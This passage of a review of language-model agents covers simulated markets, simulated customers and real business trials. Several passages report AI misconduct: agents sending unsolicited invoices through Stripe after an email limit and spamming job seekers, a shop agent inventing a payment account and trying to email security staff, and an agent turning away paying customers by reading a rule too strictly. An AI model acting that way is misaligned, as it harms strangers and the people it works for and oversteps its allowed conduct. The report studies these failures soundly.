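| o3-mini | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 95 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 60 | – | – |

Saxena and colleagues consider Qwen3-14B the closest match to people, which is fair for the size and frequency of bubbles. But human bubbles grow slowly and burst quickly, while Qwen's grow quickly and deflate slowly. The speed of the crash may matter most for testing a trading agent. An agent that needs six rounds to sell its shares could get a decent price in a Qwen bubble, but in a human one the price would collapse before it finished selling.

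The researchers put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times, changing only the random seed. Bubbles formed in about half of the runs, although only two of the six models produce bubbles on their own. In 12% of runs, the first 25 rounds were fairly calm and the turbulence came afterwards. A designer who ran such a market a few times, or stopped it halfway, could easily conclude that it was stable.

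A model's behaviour also depends on which other models are in the market. Gemini 3 Flash always forecasts 60 when it trades only with copies of itself, so testing it only that way would suggest that it calms markets. With five copies of Qwen3-14B, it soon stopped forecasting 60 and started predicting what the others would predict. It earned 536 points a round, compared with their 388, and made bubbles sharper than in markets with only Qwen. GPT-5 Mini switched more cautiously when placed with the same five copies, earned 320 points a round, and made bubbles slower to form and burst.

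### Did the models recognise the experiment?

The 2008 paper has been public for years, so the experiment may be in the models' training data. Saxena and colleagues gave each model the instructions and asked it to identify the study and its main result. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and o3 identified the experiment, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the result. The other ten did neither. Gemini 3 Flash also referred to the price rule during the experiment, although the rule was not in its instructions.

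The researchers argue that this leakage does not explain their main findings, because no model had memorised how high the human bubbles went and none copied the human results exactly. This addresses the concern that models reproduce bubbles from memory, but it does less to rule out that some models reproduce the correct price from memory. All three models that kept the price near 60 showed some leakage, and a model that can identify a famous exercise may also have memorised the textbook answer. Alternatively, these models may be better at calculating the price by dividing 3 by 0.05. An experiment with unfamiliar rules could separate these explanations.

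### Do they switch strategies for human reasons?

In the Brock and Hommes model, traders cause crashes by changing their methods, so it matters whether language models change theirs for the same reasons as people. Li and colleagues tested this with 32 simulated investors trading five US shares through 2024. Every ten trading days, each investor chose to rely on either price trends or company accounts. The investors' prompts covered every combination of four traits, with half of the investors having each trait, and the researchers checked whether investors acted in line with their traits.

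In all four models tested, loss-averse investors were more likely to stick with their method after poor results. Herding had a significant effect only in Qwen 2.5, and envy of the other method's profits only in GPT-4o Mini, both with a p-value of 0.04. Sensitivity to mispriced shares had no significant effect in any model. These three traits therefore had two significant effects in 12 tests. If none of them had any real effect, chance would produce at least two significant results about 12% of the time, so the evidence for herding and envy is weak.

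The test seems able to detect these effects, since simple rule-based traders passed for all four traits. The failure on mispricing may be partly because investors saw a company's debt and cash flow but no estimate of what its shares were worth. Li and colleagues also replayed real prices, so the investors' trades couldn't affect them. The experiment can therefore show how models respond to a prompt about herding, but not whether their herding would cause a crash.

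### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between models. Llama 3.1 70B had one of the worst pricing errors in Ouyang and Sui's study, 113.8, while its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, had an error of 0.05. Even a setting within one model can decide the outcome. Saxena and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B produced bubbles only when its reasoning mode was on.

But the same model can give very different results. GPT-4o's error was 0.79 in Henning and colleagues' study and 27.6 in Ouyang and Sui's, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.54 and 18.5. Both studies used the same share, dividends and interest rate, but they differed in the number of rounds, the practice rounds and probably the exact wording of the prompts. Ouyang and Sui even told traders in the prompt that the share was worth exactly 14 at all times, so missing information can't explain their bubbles. Chance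 may also have contributed, because Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model.

The rules of the market also affect the results. GPT-4o Mini missed the fundamental value by about 74% in Ouyang and Sui's auction. In the forecasting experiment, it overpriced the share by 26% on average and never produced a bubble. In an auction, traders need cash to push the price up, and somebody has to sell. In the forecasting market, the price rises by 9.5 if everyone raises their forecast by 10, and nobody has to pay.

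A finding about "language-model traders" therefore applies to the particular model, prompt and market rules tested. Benchmarks such as Vending-Bench 2, where language models play the suppliers, have the same problem. Replacing the suppliers' model may make the benchmark harder or easier even if its published rules stay the same.

### Adding human bias with a prompt

If language models are too rational, a designer can try telling them to be less rational. Vidler and Walsh's *Shifting Power* (2025) did this in TRIBE, a simulation of the Australian government bond market, where clients trade directly with dealers who need a steady flow of business to survive. GPT-4o Mini decided whether each available client would trade at that moment.

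| Version | Average survival, out of 1,500 steps | Client assets traded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random rules, no language model | 1,136 | 90% |
| Language model with a slight aversion to trading | 27 | 0% |
| Language model with a prompt about timeliness | 365 | 7% |

Trading stopped completely when the prompt made the simulated traders slightly averse to it. Vidler and Walsh take this as a sign of how sensitive markets are to traders' attitudes, but it is probably better evidence of how sensitive the language model is to its prompt. Slightly reluctant real clients would trade somewhat less, because people differ and some need the money. The model had to answer yes or no, and a small change in the wording apparently turned every answer into no.

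In the third version, an average of 22.8% of clients were willing to trade at any time, slightly more than the 20% in the version without a language model, yet the market lasted only a third as long. A designer who compared only these averages would have missed that willingness varied far more in the third version. In samples of ten decisions, the share of clients who said yes ranged from 0% to 100%, and runs of refusals left dealers without business.

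Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, give the language model a smaller job. Their starting point is a standard market of 1,000 rule-based traders, each of whom predicts the return on a share with a formula:

predicted return = (a × pull towards value + b × recent trend + c × noise) / (a + b + c)

The weights a, b and c differ between traders, and the noise is Gaussian. The researchers then replaced up to five of these traders with a new type called FCLAgent. In each FCLAgent, the language model Llama 3.1 8B decides whether to buy or sell, and a formula sets the order's price so that the trader doesn't rely on the model's arithmetic. The new traders place unusually large orders so a few of them can affect the market.

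The aim was to reproduce a known anomaly, that shares near their all-time high tend to have lower returns afterwards. In data for 18 Japanese shares, the coefficient that measures this effect over ten days was −0.073. In the purely rule-based market it was almost zero. With one to five FCLAgents it had the right sign, ranging from −0.03 to −0.13, but the effect did not grow steadily with the number of FCLAgents. Results also varied a lot between the five runs of each version. With five FCLAgents, the standard deviation across runs was 0.19, larger than the effect.

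The traders' decisions are better evidence for the result than the coefficients. In one run, FCLAgents bought 102 times and sold 291 times when the price was at a new high. In a separate single-decision test, GPT-4o sold in 97 of 100 trials when its shares had gained and were at a record high, and bought in 90 of 100 when they had lost and were at a record low. Human traders lean the same way, but less uniformly, so a market full of traders like these would have far less disagreement than a real one.

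### Ticks on a checklist

Hashimoto and colleagues also checked that their market still showed the main stylised facts. The results reveal how little such a checklist can demand:

| Statistic of one-minute returns | Real shares | No language-model traders | Five FCLAgents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurtosis | 7.85 | 5.11 | 5.87 |
| Correlation between sizes of moves one minute apart | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
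| Five minutes apart | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Ten minutes apart | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Correlation between size of move and trading volume | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Every simulated value in the table passed the test, which only requires the value to be positive. But after five minutes, the simulated market had lost most of its volatility clustering, while the real market had kept most of it. The link between trading volume and price moves was about a sixth as strong as in the real market. Markets with and without language models also got the same results on the checklist, so it could not show whether adding the models made the traders behave more like people.

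*MarketSim*, one of the largest simulators of 2026, has more than 15,000 participants, who trade through a realistic order book. In each simulated investment firm, a language model acts as fund manager. It reads news, policy documents and earnings reports, then sets a strategy that fast rule-based traders carry out. Simpler programs play private investors and market makers. The simulator covers shares from eight sectors in three situations: the American tariff announcement of April 2025, the market's reaction to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in January 2025, and company earnings reports.

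*MarketSim* reports that it reproduces five stylised facts and follows real prices with an average error of 3.48%. A small error is easy to achieve over short periods. In the paper's example, a share trades between roughly $94 and $98 over a few days, so a constant forecast of $96 would never be more than about 2% off. The simulator's error should therefore be compared with that of a forecast of no change. If the training data for the fund managers' language model covered the simulated events, it may also have included how prices reacted.

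The paper lists black swan events among the features its simulation captures. A simulation that gives traders the real news about a known shock tests how they react to bad news, but the designer already knows what is coming, and the traders may too.

In *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* (November 2026), Niu, Li and colleagues question the practice of comparing a simulated price path with the historical one. They use the TwinMarket simulator to run five separate markets for Chinese industry indices, each with ten language-model traders. Every morning, all traders see a public reference level for the index, which they are not told to follow. In one version, this is the level at which the real index closed that day. In the other, the real index's move is reversed, so if it rose from 1,000 to 1,050, the traders see 950.

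The researchers scored how closely the simulated price followed the announced path, with 1 as a perfect match. Without news, the score was 0.918 for the true path and 0.884 for the mirror image, so the market followed an invented history almost as well as the real one. With news, the scores fell to 0.831 and 0.782, but the gap between them widened slightly, from 0.034 to 0.049. Niu and colleagues read this as a sign that the news helped traders distinguish the true path from the false one, though with only five markets the change is modest evidence. The high score for the mirror image matters more, because a researcher who had run only the true version would have seen an excellent match with history and might have credited the traders with understanding the economy.

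### The same statistics, a different response

Matching the stylised facts is still a reasonable minimum requirement for a simulator that tests how agents handle extreme losses, but many different mechanisms can meet it. Fat tails can come from zero-intelligence traders, from Gaussian noise fed through the formula that Hashimoto and colleagues use, from traders who switch between trading on value and following trends, or from random draws of past days.

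These mechanisms can react very differently when an agent trades. Suppose an agent in the market with a fundamental value of 60 sells half of a large holding, which pushes the price down to 55, and plans to sell the rest three rounds later. By then the price will have recovered to 59.85 if 30% of the other traders follow the trend, but fallen further to 54.56 if all of them do. In a replay of recorded prices, the first sale has no effect and the agent sells the rest at the recorded price. An agent that always sells as fast as possible could therefore look sensible in the replay and do serious damage in a market of trend followers.

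Defenders of checklists can argue that a longer, stricter list would exclude many of the wrong mechanisms, and the ABIDES tests partly support this. The tests revealed several failures that a test for fat tails alone would have missed, and showed that the mixed population was more realistic in some respects. But most of the patterns on such lists describe an undisturbed market. Two simulators can reproduce all of them and still produce different results after a large sale.

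Vyetrenko and colleagues' catalogue includes one directly relevant pattern, which is how far prices move when buy orders outnumber sell orders or the reverse. They did not report testing ABIDES for it. If a simulator will be used to test agents that place large orders, checking for this pattern would be more useful than confirming fat tails again.

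## Simulated customers compared with real people

A designer can check a simulated market against records of how real prices moved after large sales. Records of customers are harder to use because the customers were responding to someone other than the agent being tested. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) explains that a customer replayed from a record should keep the original person's needs but has to respond to an agent that may act differently. Some researchers therefore give the same tasks to real people and simulated customers and compare the conversations.

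### A formula or a language model

CEO-Bench, the simulated software company, uses formulas. Chen and colleagues give every customer a required quality that rises with the price:

required quality = q_low + (q_high − q_low) × s

Here q_low and q_high are the customer's lowest and highest standards, and s increases from near 0 to near 1 as the price rises relative to the customer's budget. If the standards run from 40 to 80 and s is 0.5 at the current price, the customer requires a quality of 60 and subscribes to a product rated 62. If a competitor then raises the customer's expectations by three points, the customer cancels on the next billing day.

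Such a customer can't bear a grudge unless the designer writes a formula for it. Chen and colleagues wrote one:

satisfaction today = λ × satisfaction yesterday + (1 − λ) × (experienced quality − required quality)

With λ at 0.9, an outage that cuts quality by ten points for a day lowers satisfaction by one point, and 22 days later that drop has shrunk to a tenth of a point. Other formulas make unhappy customers more likely to complain in public, but none covers a customer who wants revenge or one who panics because others are leaving.

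The alternative is to give a language model a goal and some background, and let it write the customer's messages. The simulated customer can then bluff, misunderstand a question or take offence without a script, but it mostly cooperates. Companies train language models to be helpful assistants, and the models seem to keep much of that manner when they play customers.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

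τ-bench is a widely used test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up exactly as it should. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States to role-play the customers in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

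The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

Differences in how people and GPT-4o replied to the agent may explain this. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant typed only a name and postcode, got an authentication error, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote complete, friendly sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking. The person repeated that it was the wrong reservation, but GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that booking.

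Zhou and colleagues combine six measures into a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 compare communication style, the way customers give information, their requests for clarification and their reactions to errors. Each is an average over several behaviours, which the researchers count with word lists and text patterns. If M is the simulator's rate for a behaviour and H is the human rate, the score is:

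100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of what people sent but only 1.0% of what GPT-4o sent, which gives a score of 7.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how much the agent's success rate differs between simulated and real customers. The researchers group tasks by difficulty, take the absolute difference in each group, and average the differences. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

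| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | Outcome gap (ECE, in points) | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 11.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
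| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 14.0 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 10.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31 simulators. More capable models are often worse at simulating customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash. A benchmark designer who upgrades the model behind the customers could therefore make them less realistic.

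The outcome column is more encouraging than the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet talks very little like a person, but its outcome gap is as small as the gap between different groups of people. The overall difference in success rates can't exceed the outcome gap, so using Claude as the customer can have inflated the agent's score by at most about eight points. For someone who only wants to know how often an agent completes its tasks, this matters more than how the customer talks.

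The participants were also fairly calm. In a sample of 50 tasks, they used emotional words in 1.3% of their messages, the same rate as GPT-5 Mini. They were playing a role with no money at stake, so although the study is a good guide to how ordinary customers write, it is a poor guide to how they behave when a company has lost their savings.

### Satisfied customers and failed tasks

After each conversation, the participants filled in a survey. GPT-5.1 rated the same agent 1.11 points higher than they did for seeming human, on a three-point scale, and 0.83 points higher on whether it would use the agent again, on a five-point scale. It rated task success slightly lower than they did, by 0.15 points.

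People's verdicts bore little relation to τ-bench's. They considered 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those that it scored as successes to be failures or only partly successful. The benchmark may sometimes be too strict, since a request can have more than one acceptable solution. But customers can't see the database, and some were probably satisfied because they had not yet noticed a mistake that they would later complain about to a real shop.

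Simulated customers overlook failures too. *GAUGE* (2026) reports satisfied-but-failed rates of 66.7% with customers played by GPT-5.4 and 43.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and sets a target of 20% for a valid signal. The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study would also seem to miss that target, so a simulated customer who catches every mistake might be less realistic.

Training can bring simulated users' ratings closer to those of real people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tested trained simulators on 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing. Their ratings correlated better with the real users' ratings than those of models that were only prompted.

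### Customers in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks, first changing only the model that played the customer. Over all 115 tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two laboratories that used different customer models could therefore publish scores nearly nine points apart for the same agent.

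To choose tasks for the comparison with people, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer. They then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did four tasks each.

With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% in simulation. On tasks it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of these participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, the rate fell to 39.0%. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make agents look too weak on the hardest tasks and too strong on moderately difficult ones.

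The result for hard tasks is partly due to how the tasks were chosen. A task with a 20% success rate will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so a new set of simulated runs would probably also have scored above 0% on these tasks. Selection can't explain the result for moderate tasks in the same way, but the simulated figure there comes from only three tasks and 15 runs.

The groups of participants had different success rates:

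| Participants | Agent's success rate | Outcome gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

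The difference between the two American dialect groups is large and remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It grew to 19 points among people over 55, although one of the groups had only 22 members. All speakers of Standard American English in the study were white and all speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, so the data can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups.

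The differences between countries were not statistically significant, so the ranking of India, Kenya and Nigeria in the last column means little. With about 27 conversations per difficulty level in each country, chance alone would produce an outcome gap of roughly seven points even if the simulated customers matched real people perfectly.

### Where the two studies agree and clash

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
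| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks given to people | 165, airline and shop | 18, shop only, balanced by difficulty |
| Participants | 451 in the United States | Nine groups in four countries, most with about 40 people |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| How they measured difficulty | Average success over all simulators | Five runs with GPT-4o as the customer |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US) |
| Success with simulated customers | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% on the same tasks |
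| Outcome gap with GPT-4o as the customer | 9.6 points | 15.1 points (US) |

Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite and, on average, usually too easy for agents to serve. Seshadri and colleagues found that people and simulators both average about 12 to 13 words per message, but Zhou and colleagues call simulators too wordy. Both can be right if people mix very short messages with long ones and simulators always write medium ones.

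The disagreement over hard tasks matters more, because it determines whether a simulated score is a safe upper limit. If simulated customers were always easier than real people, an agent that fails with them would also fail with people. Seshadri and colleagues' results contradict that assumption for hard tasks, but their way of sorting tasks exaggerates the effect. Zhou and colleagues used a steadier measure of difficulty. However, their outcome gap doesn't distinguish whether agents did better with simulated customers or with people, so it can't show whether hard tasks were the exception.

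Some of the human failures may also come from the role-play. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human participants and 45 with simulated customers. They traced 62% of the human failures to the user alone, compared with 40% of the simulated ones. One task card describes a customer whose credit card is short of funds and who has four fallback plans to try in order. A participant has to remember these instructions, whereas a real customer already knows what they want. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding conversations in which a participant had played the role badly.

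Each study tested people with only one agent, so neither can show whether simulated customers rank agents in the right order. *GAUGE* reports that the ranking of 25 agents stayed similar when the simulator changed, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the correlation was only 0.51 among the top 11. This suggests that rankings are more reliable when agents differ greatly, although both simulators were language models and could share the same bias.

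### Customers who always promise to follow advice

The difference in manner is even larger outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 by simulated users. Both groups asked an AI assistant for help planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of study.

| | Simulated users | People |
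| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave only positive feedback | 99.6% | 25% |
| Wrote politely | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 96% | 14% |
| Length of a message, in tokens (word fragments) | 178 | 37 |
| Messages per conversation | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Most people gave no feedback and moved on to the next question. GPT-4o judged what was polite and what was neutral, and it agreed with manual checks at least 89% of the time. The two groups did not have identical tasks or assistants, but that could hardly explain a twentyfold difference in politeness.

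The promises are the most worrying result for a simulated company, because if customers accept nearly every suggestion, almost any sales pitch will seem to work.

### Making customers difficult

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5 Mini less pleasant by telling it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the model expressed too much uncertainty and used emotional words half as often, despite the instruction to show frustration. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested only one prompt, on 50 tasks, so another may work better.

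Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built the difficult behaviour into the program around the language model that writes the customers' messages. Their simulated customers ask for services that don't exist, wander off the subject, lose patience or send incomplete messages. A hand-written rule controls impatience. Each failure or delay makes an angry message more likely, and after the first outburst the customer stays cynical for the rest of the conversation.

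Across five agents and two benchmarks, customers who wandered off the subject lowered success rates by an average of 29%, and impatient ones by about 11%. Agents lost time apologising in conversations limited to 30 steps. GPT-4.1 Mini coped well with one bad habit at a time, but its success rate on booking tasks fell from 92.7% to 76.1% when customers both wandered off and sent incomplete messages. With a simulator that was only prompted to behave this way, the rate was 87.6%.

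Shim and colleagues took the four behaviours from marketing research and real chat logs, which is a sound starting point. Nine people compared the resulting conversations with those from the prompt-only simulator and preferred the new ones about 70% of the time. This shows which simulator seems more realistic, but the researchers did not compare either with real difficult customers. Their program also makes every customer eventually provide all the necessary information, although real angry customers often leave instead.

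A simulated customer that is harder for agents to serve isn't necessarily more realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes UserLM, a model trained on real conversations, as exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. Zhou and colleagues also found lower success rates with UserLM-8B, but they attribute them to its poor grasp of the customer's role, as it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

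*From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas* (Zhang, Ling and colleagues), presented at the ICML conference in 2026, uses synthetic business data to create simulated merchants who are signing up as sellers. They have seven adjustable personality traits and include ten adversarial types designed to trigger known weaknesses of agents. A basic agent failed with 61% of the adversarial customers, and one that reasoned step by step failed with 50%. Agents that kept track of what they believed about the conversation reached their goal 75% to 77% of the time. The abstract mentions no comparison with real sellers. The test helped the developers choose between agents, which is useful even if no real seller behaves like the ten types, but the failure rates can't predict how often an agent would fail in use.

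Personality settings also work less reliably than they appear to. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) gave 20 model configurations a detailed profile containing one trait to be tested, without naming it. The best configurations acted in line with the trait in up to 84.7% of tasks, but their consistency across four kinds of interaction was only 37.9% to 64.3%. So a model told to play a stingy customer may haggle in conversation but choose the expensive option in a form.

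*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) did include a check with real people. It trained an assistant on simulated users whose impatience followed a simple rule. Real participants answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions, a behaviour the rule was not designed to capture. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough. The training still helped with real people, so a simulated customer can be good enough for training even if it does not match human behaviour accurately.

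### Why use a formula at all?

Chen and colleagues prefer formulas because an agent can't persuade a formula, and they criticise the Vending-Bench family for its gullible suppliers. They don't measure how often such suppliers give in, but the problem is plausible because the simulated users studied by Wang and colleagues promised to follow the assistant's suggestions in 96% of conversations.

In CEO-Bench, large business clients bargain by formula. If M is the highest price that the product's quality justifies to the client, the client's offer in round r is:

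offer = M − γ^r × (M − f × M)

Here f sets the opening offer and γ sets how fast later offers rise. With M at $100, f at 0.6 and γ at 0.5, the client offers $60, then $80, $90 and $95. It stops replying after a set number of rounds. The client makes the same offers whether the agent invents a rival bidder or tells the truth.

An agent can also exploit a formula, for example by learning that refusing the first few offers gets a better deal. But the designer can find such a weakness by reading the formula, whereas a language model's weaknesses only show up in conversation and may change with the next version.

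A serious weakness of formulas, however, is that they can't test whether customers can deceive the agent, and real customers have tricked shop-running agents into bad deals. A designer could combine the two methods, using a formula to determine whether the customer buys and a language model to write the customer's messages. The agent would then have to deal with vague, rude or dishonest customers but could not flatter them into a purchase. A panic would still happen only if the designer had put one into the formula.

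## Agents tested with real money, real customers and real prices

When an agent sells to real people, its testers don't have to choose between a formula and a language model to simulate customers, or guess how often customers cheat. But most real trials produce only a few results, and nobody can repeat them under the same conditions.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

For Make Me a Million-Bench, Andon Labs asked three models to think up businesses and compete for the highest profit. Each model started five on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 for each business. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email. There were four main rules:

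- The agent could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers.
- Refunds had to be easy.
- Products had to reach the customer within 24 hours.
- Customers must not be able to get the same thing by simply asking a chatbot.

After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money:

| Model | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss | Sales | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18 and $254 | 0 | $0 |
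| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95 and $503 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130 and $311 | 1 | $128 |

These figures leave out the cost of running the models, so the true losses were larger.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. A program that did nothing would have beaten it. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports Andon Labs' comment that the model preferred doing nothing more out of pessimism than because of data. The pessimism helped it over 77 hours, but an agent that behaved this way for a year would never find a business that works.

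Claude Fable 5.2 earned most of its revenue from permit reports for builders and printed programmes for funerals. The funeral business took in about $338 but lost $503, so it must have spent about $840. That loss was half of Claude's total. With results this uneven and only five businesses per model, the gap between Claude's average and GPT's could easily be luck. GPT's lead over Gemini 4 Neon is harder to attribute to luck.

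All 12 sales came through Google Ads. Claude turned 1.7% of clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At that rate, its 11 sales would have taken about 650 clicks. A 4% rate would have turned those clicks into 26 sales, worth about $1,640 at Claude's average of $63 per sale. Claude's five businesses spent about $1,710 in total, so they would nearly have broken even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil. This fits Andon Labs' conclusion that current models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

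In the same laboratory's simulated vending business, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into more than $15,000. The gap between the simulated and real results doesn't measure how unrealistic the simulator is. A simulated run lasts a year, and after three days a simulated agent would probably be behind too, because it would have paid for stock it hadn't sold. The two trials also used different versions of the model. The most important difference is that Vending-Bench 2 supplies customers by formula, whereas the agents in the real trial had to come up with something strangers wanted and then reach them. A fair comparison would have the same model run a real vending machine and a simulated one for the same length of time.

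### Invoices for work nobody ordered

Another trial had no rule against unsolicited messages, and it went much worse. Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could (*7 AI models ran real businesses*, 2026).

Only 11 genuine visitors came to the agents' websites, and no customer paid anything. The agents lost about $360 in transactions, and running the models cost another $2,800.

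Qwen 3.8 offered to audit software projects. When its email service limited its messages, it switched to the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices itself, and sent 50 invoices worth $12,350 to strangers who had ordered nothing. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and emailed them until one started a thread to complain. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

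An established product did not help much either. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent took over a working phone app for 24 hours. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, and there was no new revenue.

These trials produced no sales to compare, so they provide very little evidence about which model is best at business. They do show that an agent's own conduct can cause a disaster, a risk that simulators mostly leave out. For example, CEO-Bench's published formulas don't cover strangers who receive false bills or an email provider that blocks the company's account.

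### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in early 2025. Employees ordered through the office chat. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler, so only the customers were fully real.

An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and the agent sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It gave discount codes to people who argued for them. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. Later it announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing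 a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to the company's security team.

Something similar to the last episode had already happened in simulation, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to contact the FBI over a $2 fee. So even a crude simulator can reveal how an agent breaks down by itself during a long task. The original Vending-Bench could not reveal the agent's tendency to give discounts, because it calculated demand with a formula and had no customers who could haggle.

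Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a shop that ran better with newer models, better tools and a second agent as chief executive. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a procedure that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds.

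Some of the improvement may have come from the customers. Anthropic mentions that its employees had grown tired of pressing the agent for deals. In a simulator, researchers could run the old agent with the less demanding customers to separate this effect from that of the changes to the agent, which they can't do in an office.

The employees also found new tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were eager to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee claimed without evidence that everyone in their part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggestion. The shopkeeper agent believed this, confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that the colleague had been elected to the job. When someone reported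 thefts from the fridge, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

By June 2026 the shop seems to have been running smoothly. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better. He has an interest in saying so, and a convincing test of his claim would need a similar shop run by people. The customers are also unusual. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real machines, all in the offices of AI companies or companies close to the field.

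Andon Labs has also let agents run a café in Stockholm. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000 there before a GPT model replaced it. With only one café, we can't know whether the GPT model would have lost less in the same months.

### Seventy journalists and a forged board resolution

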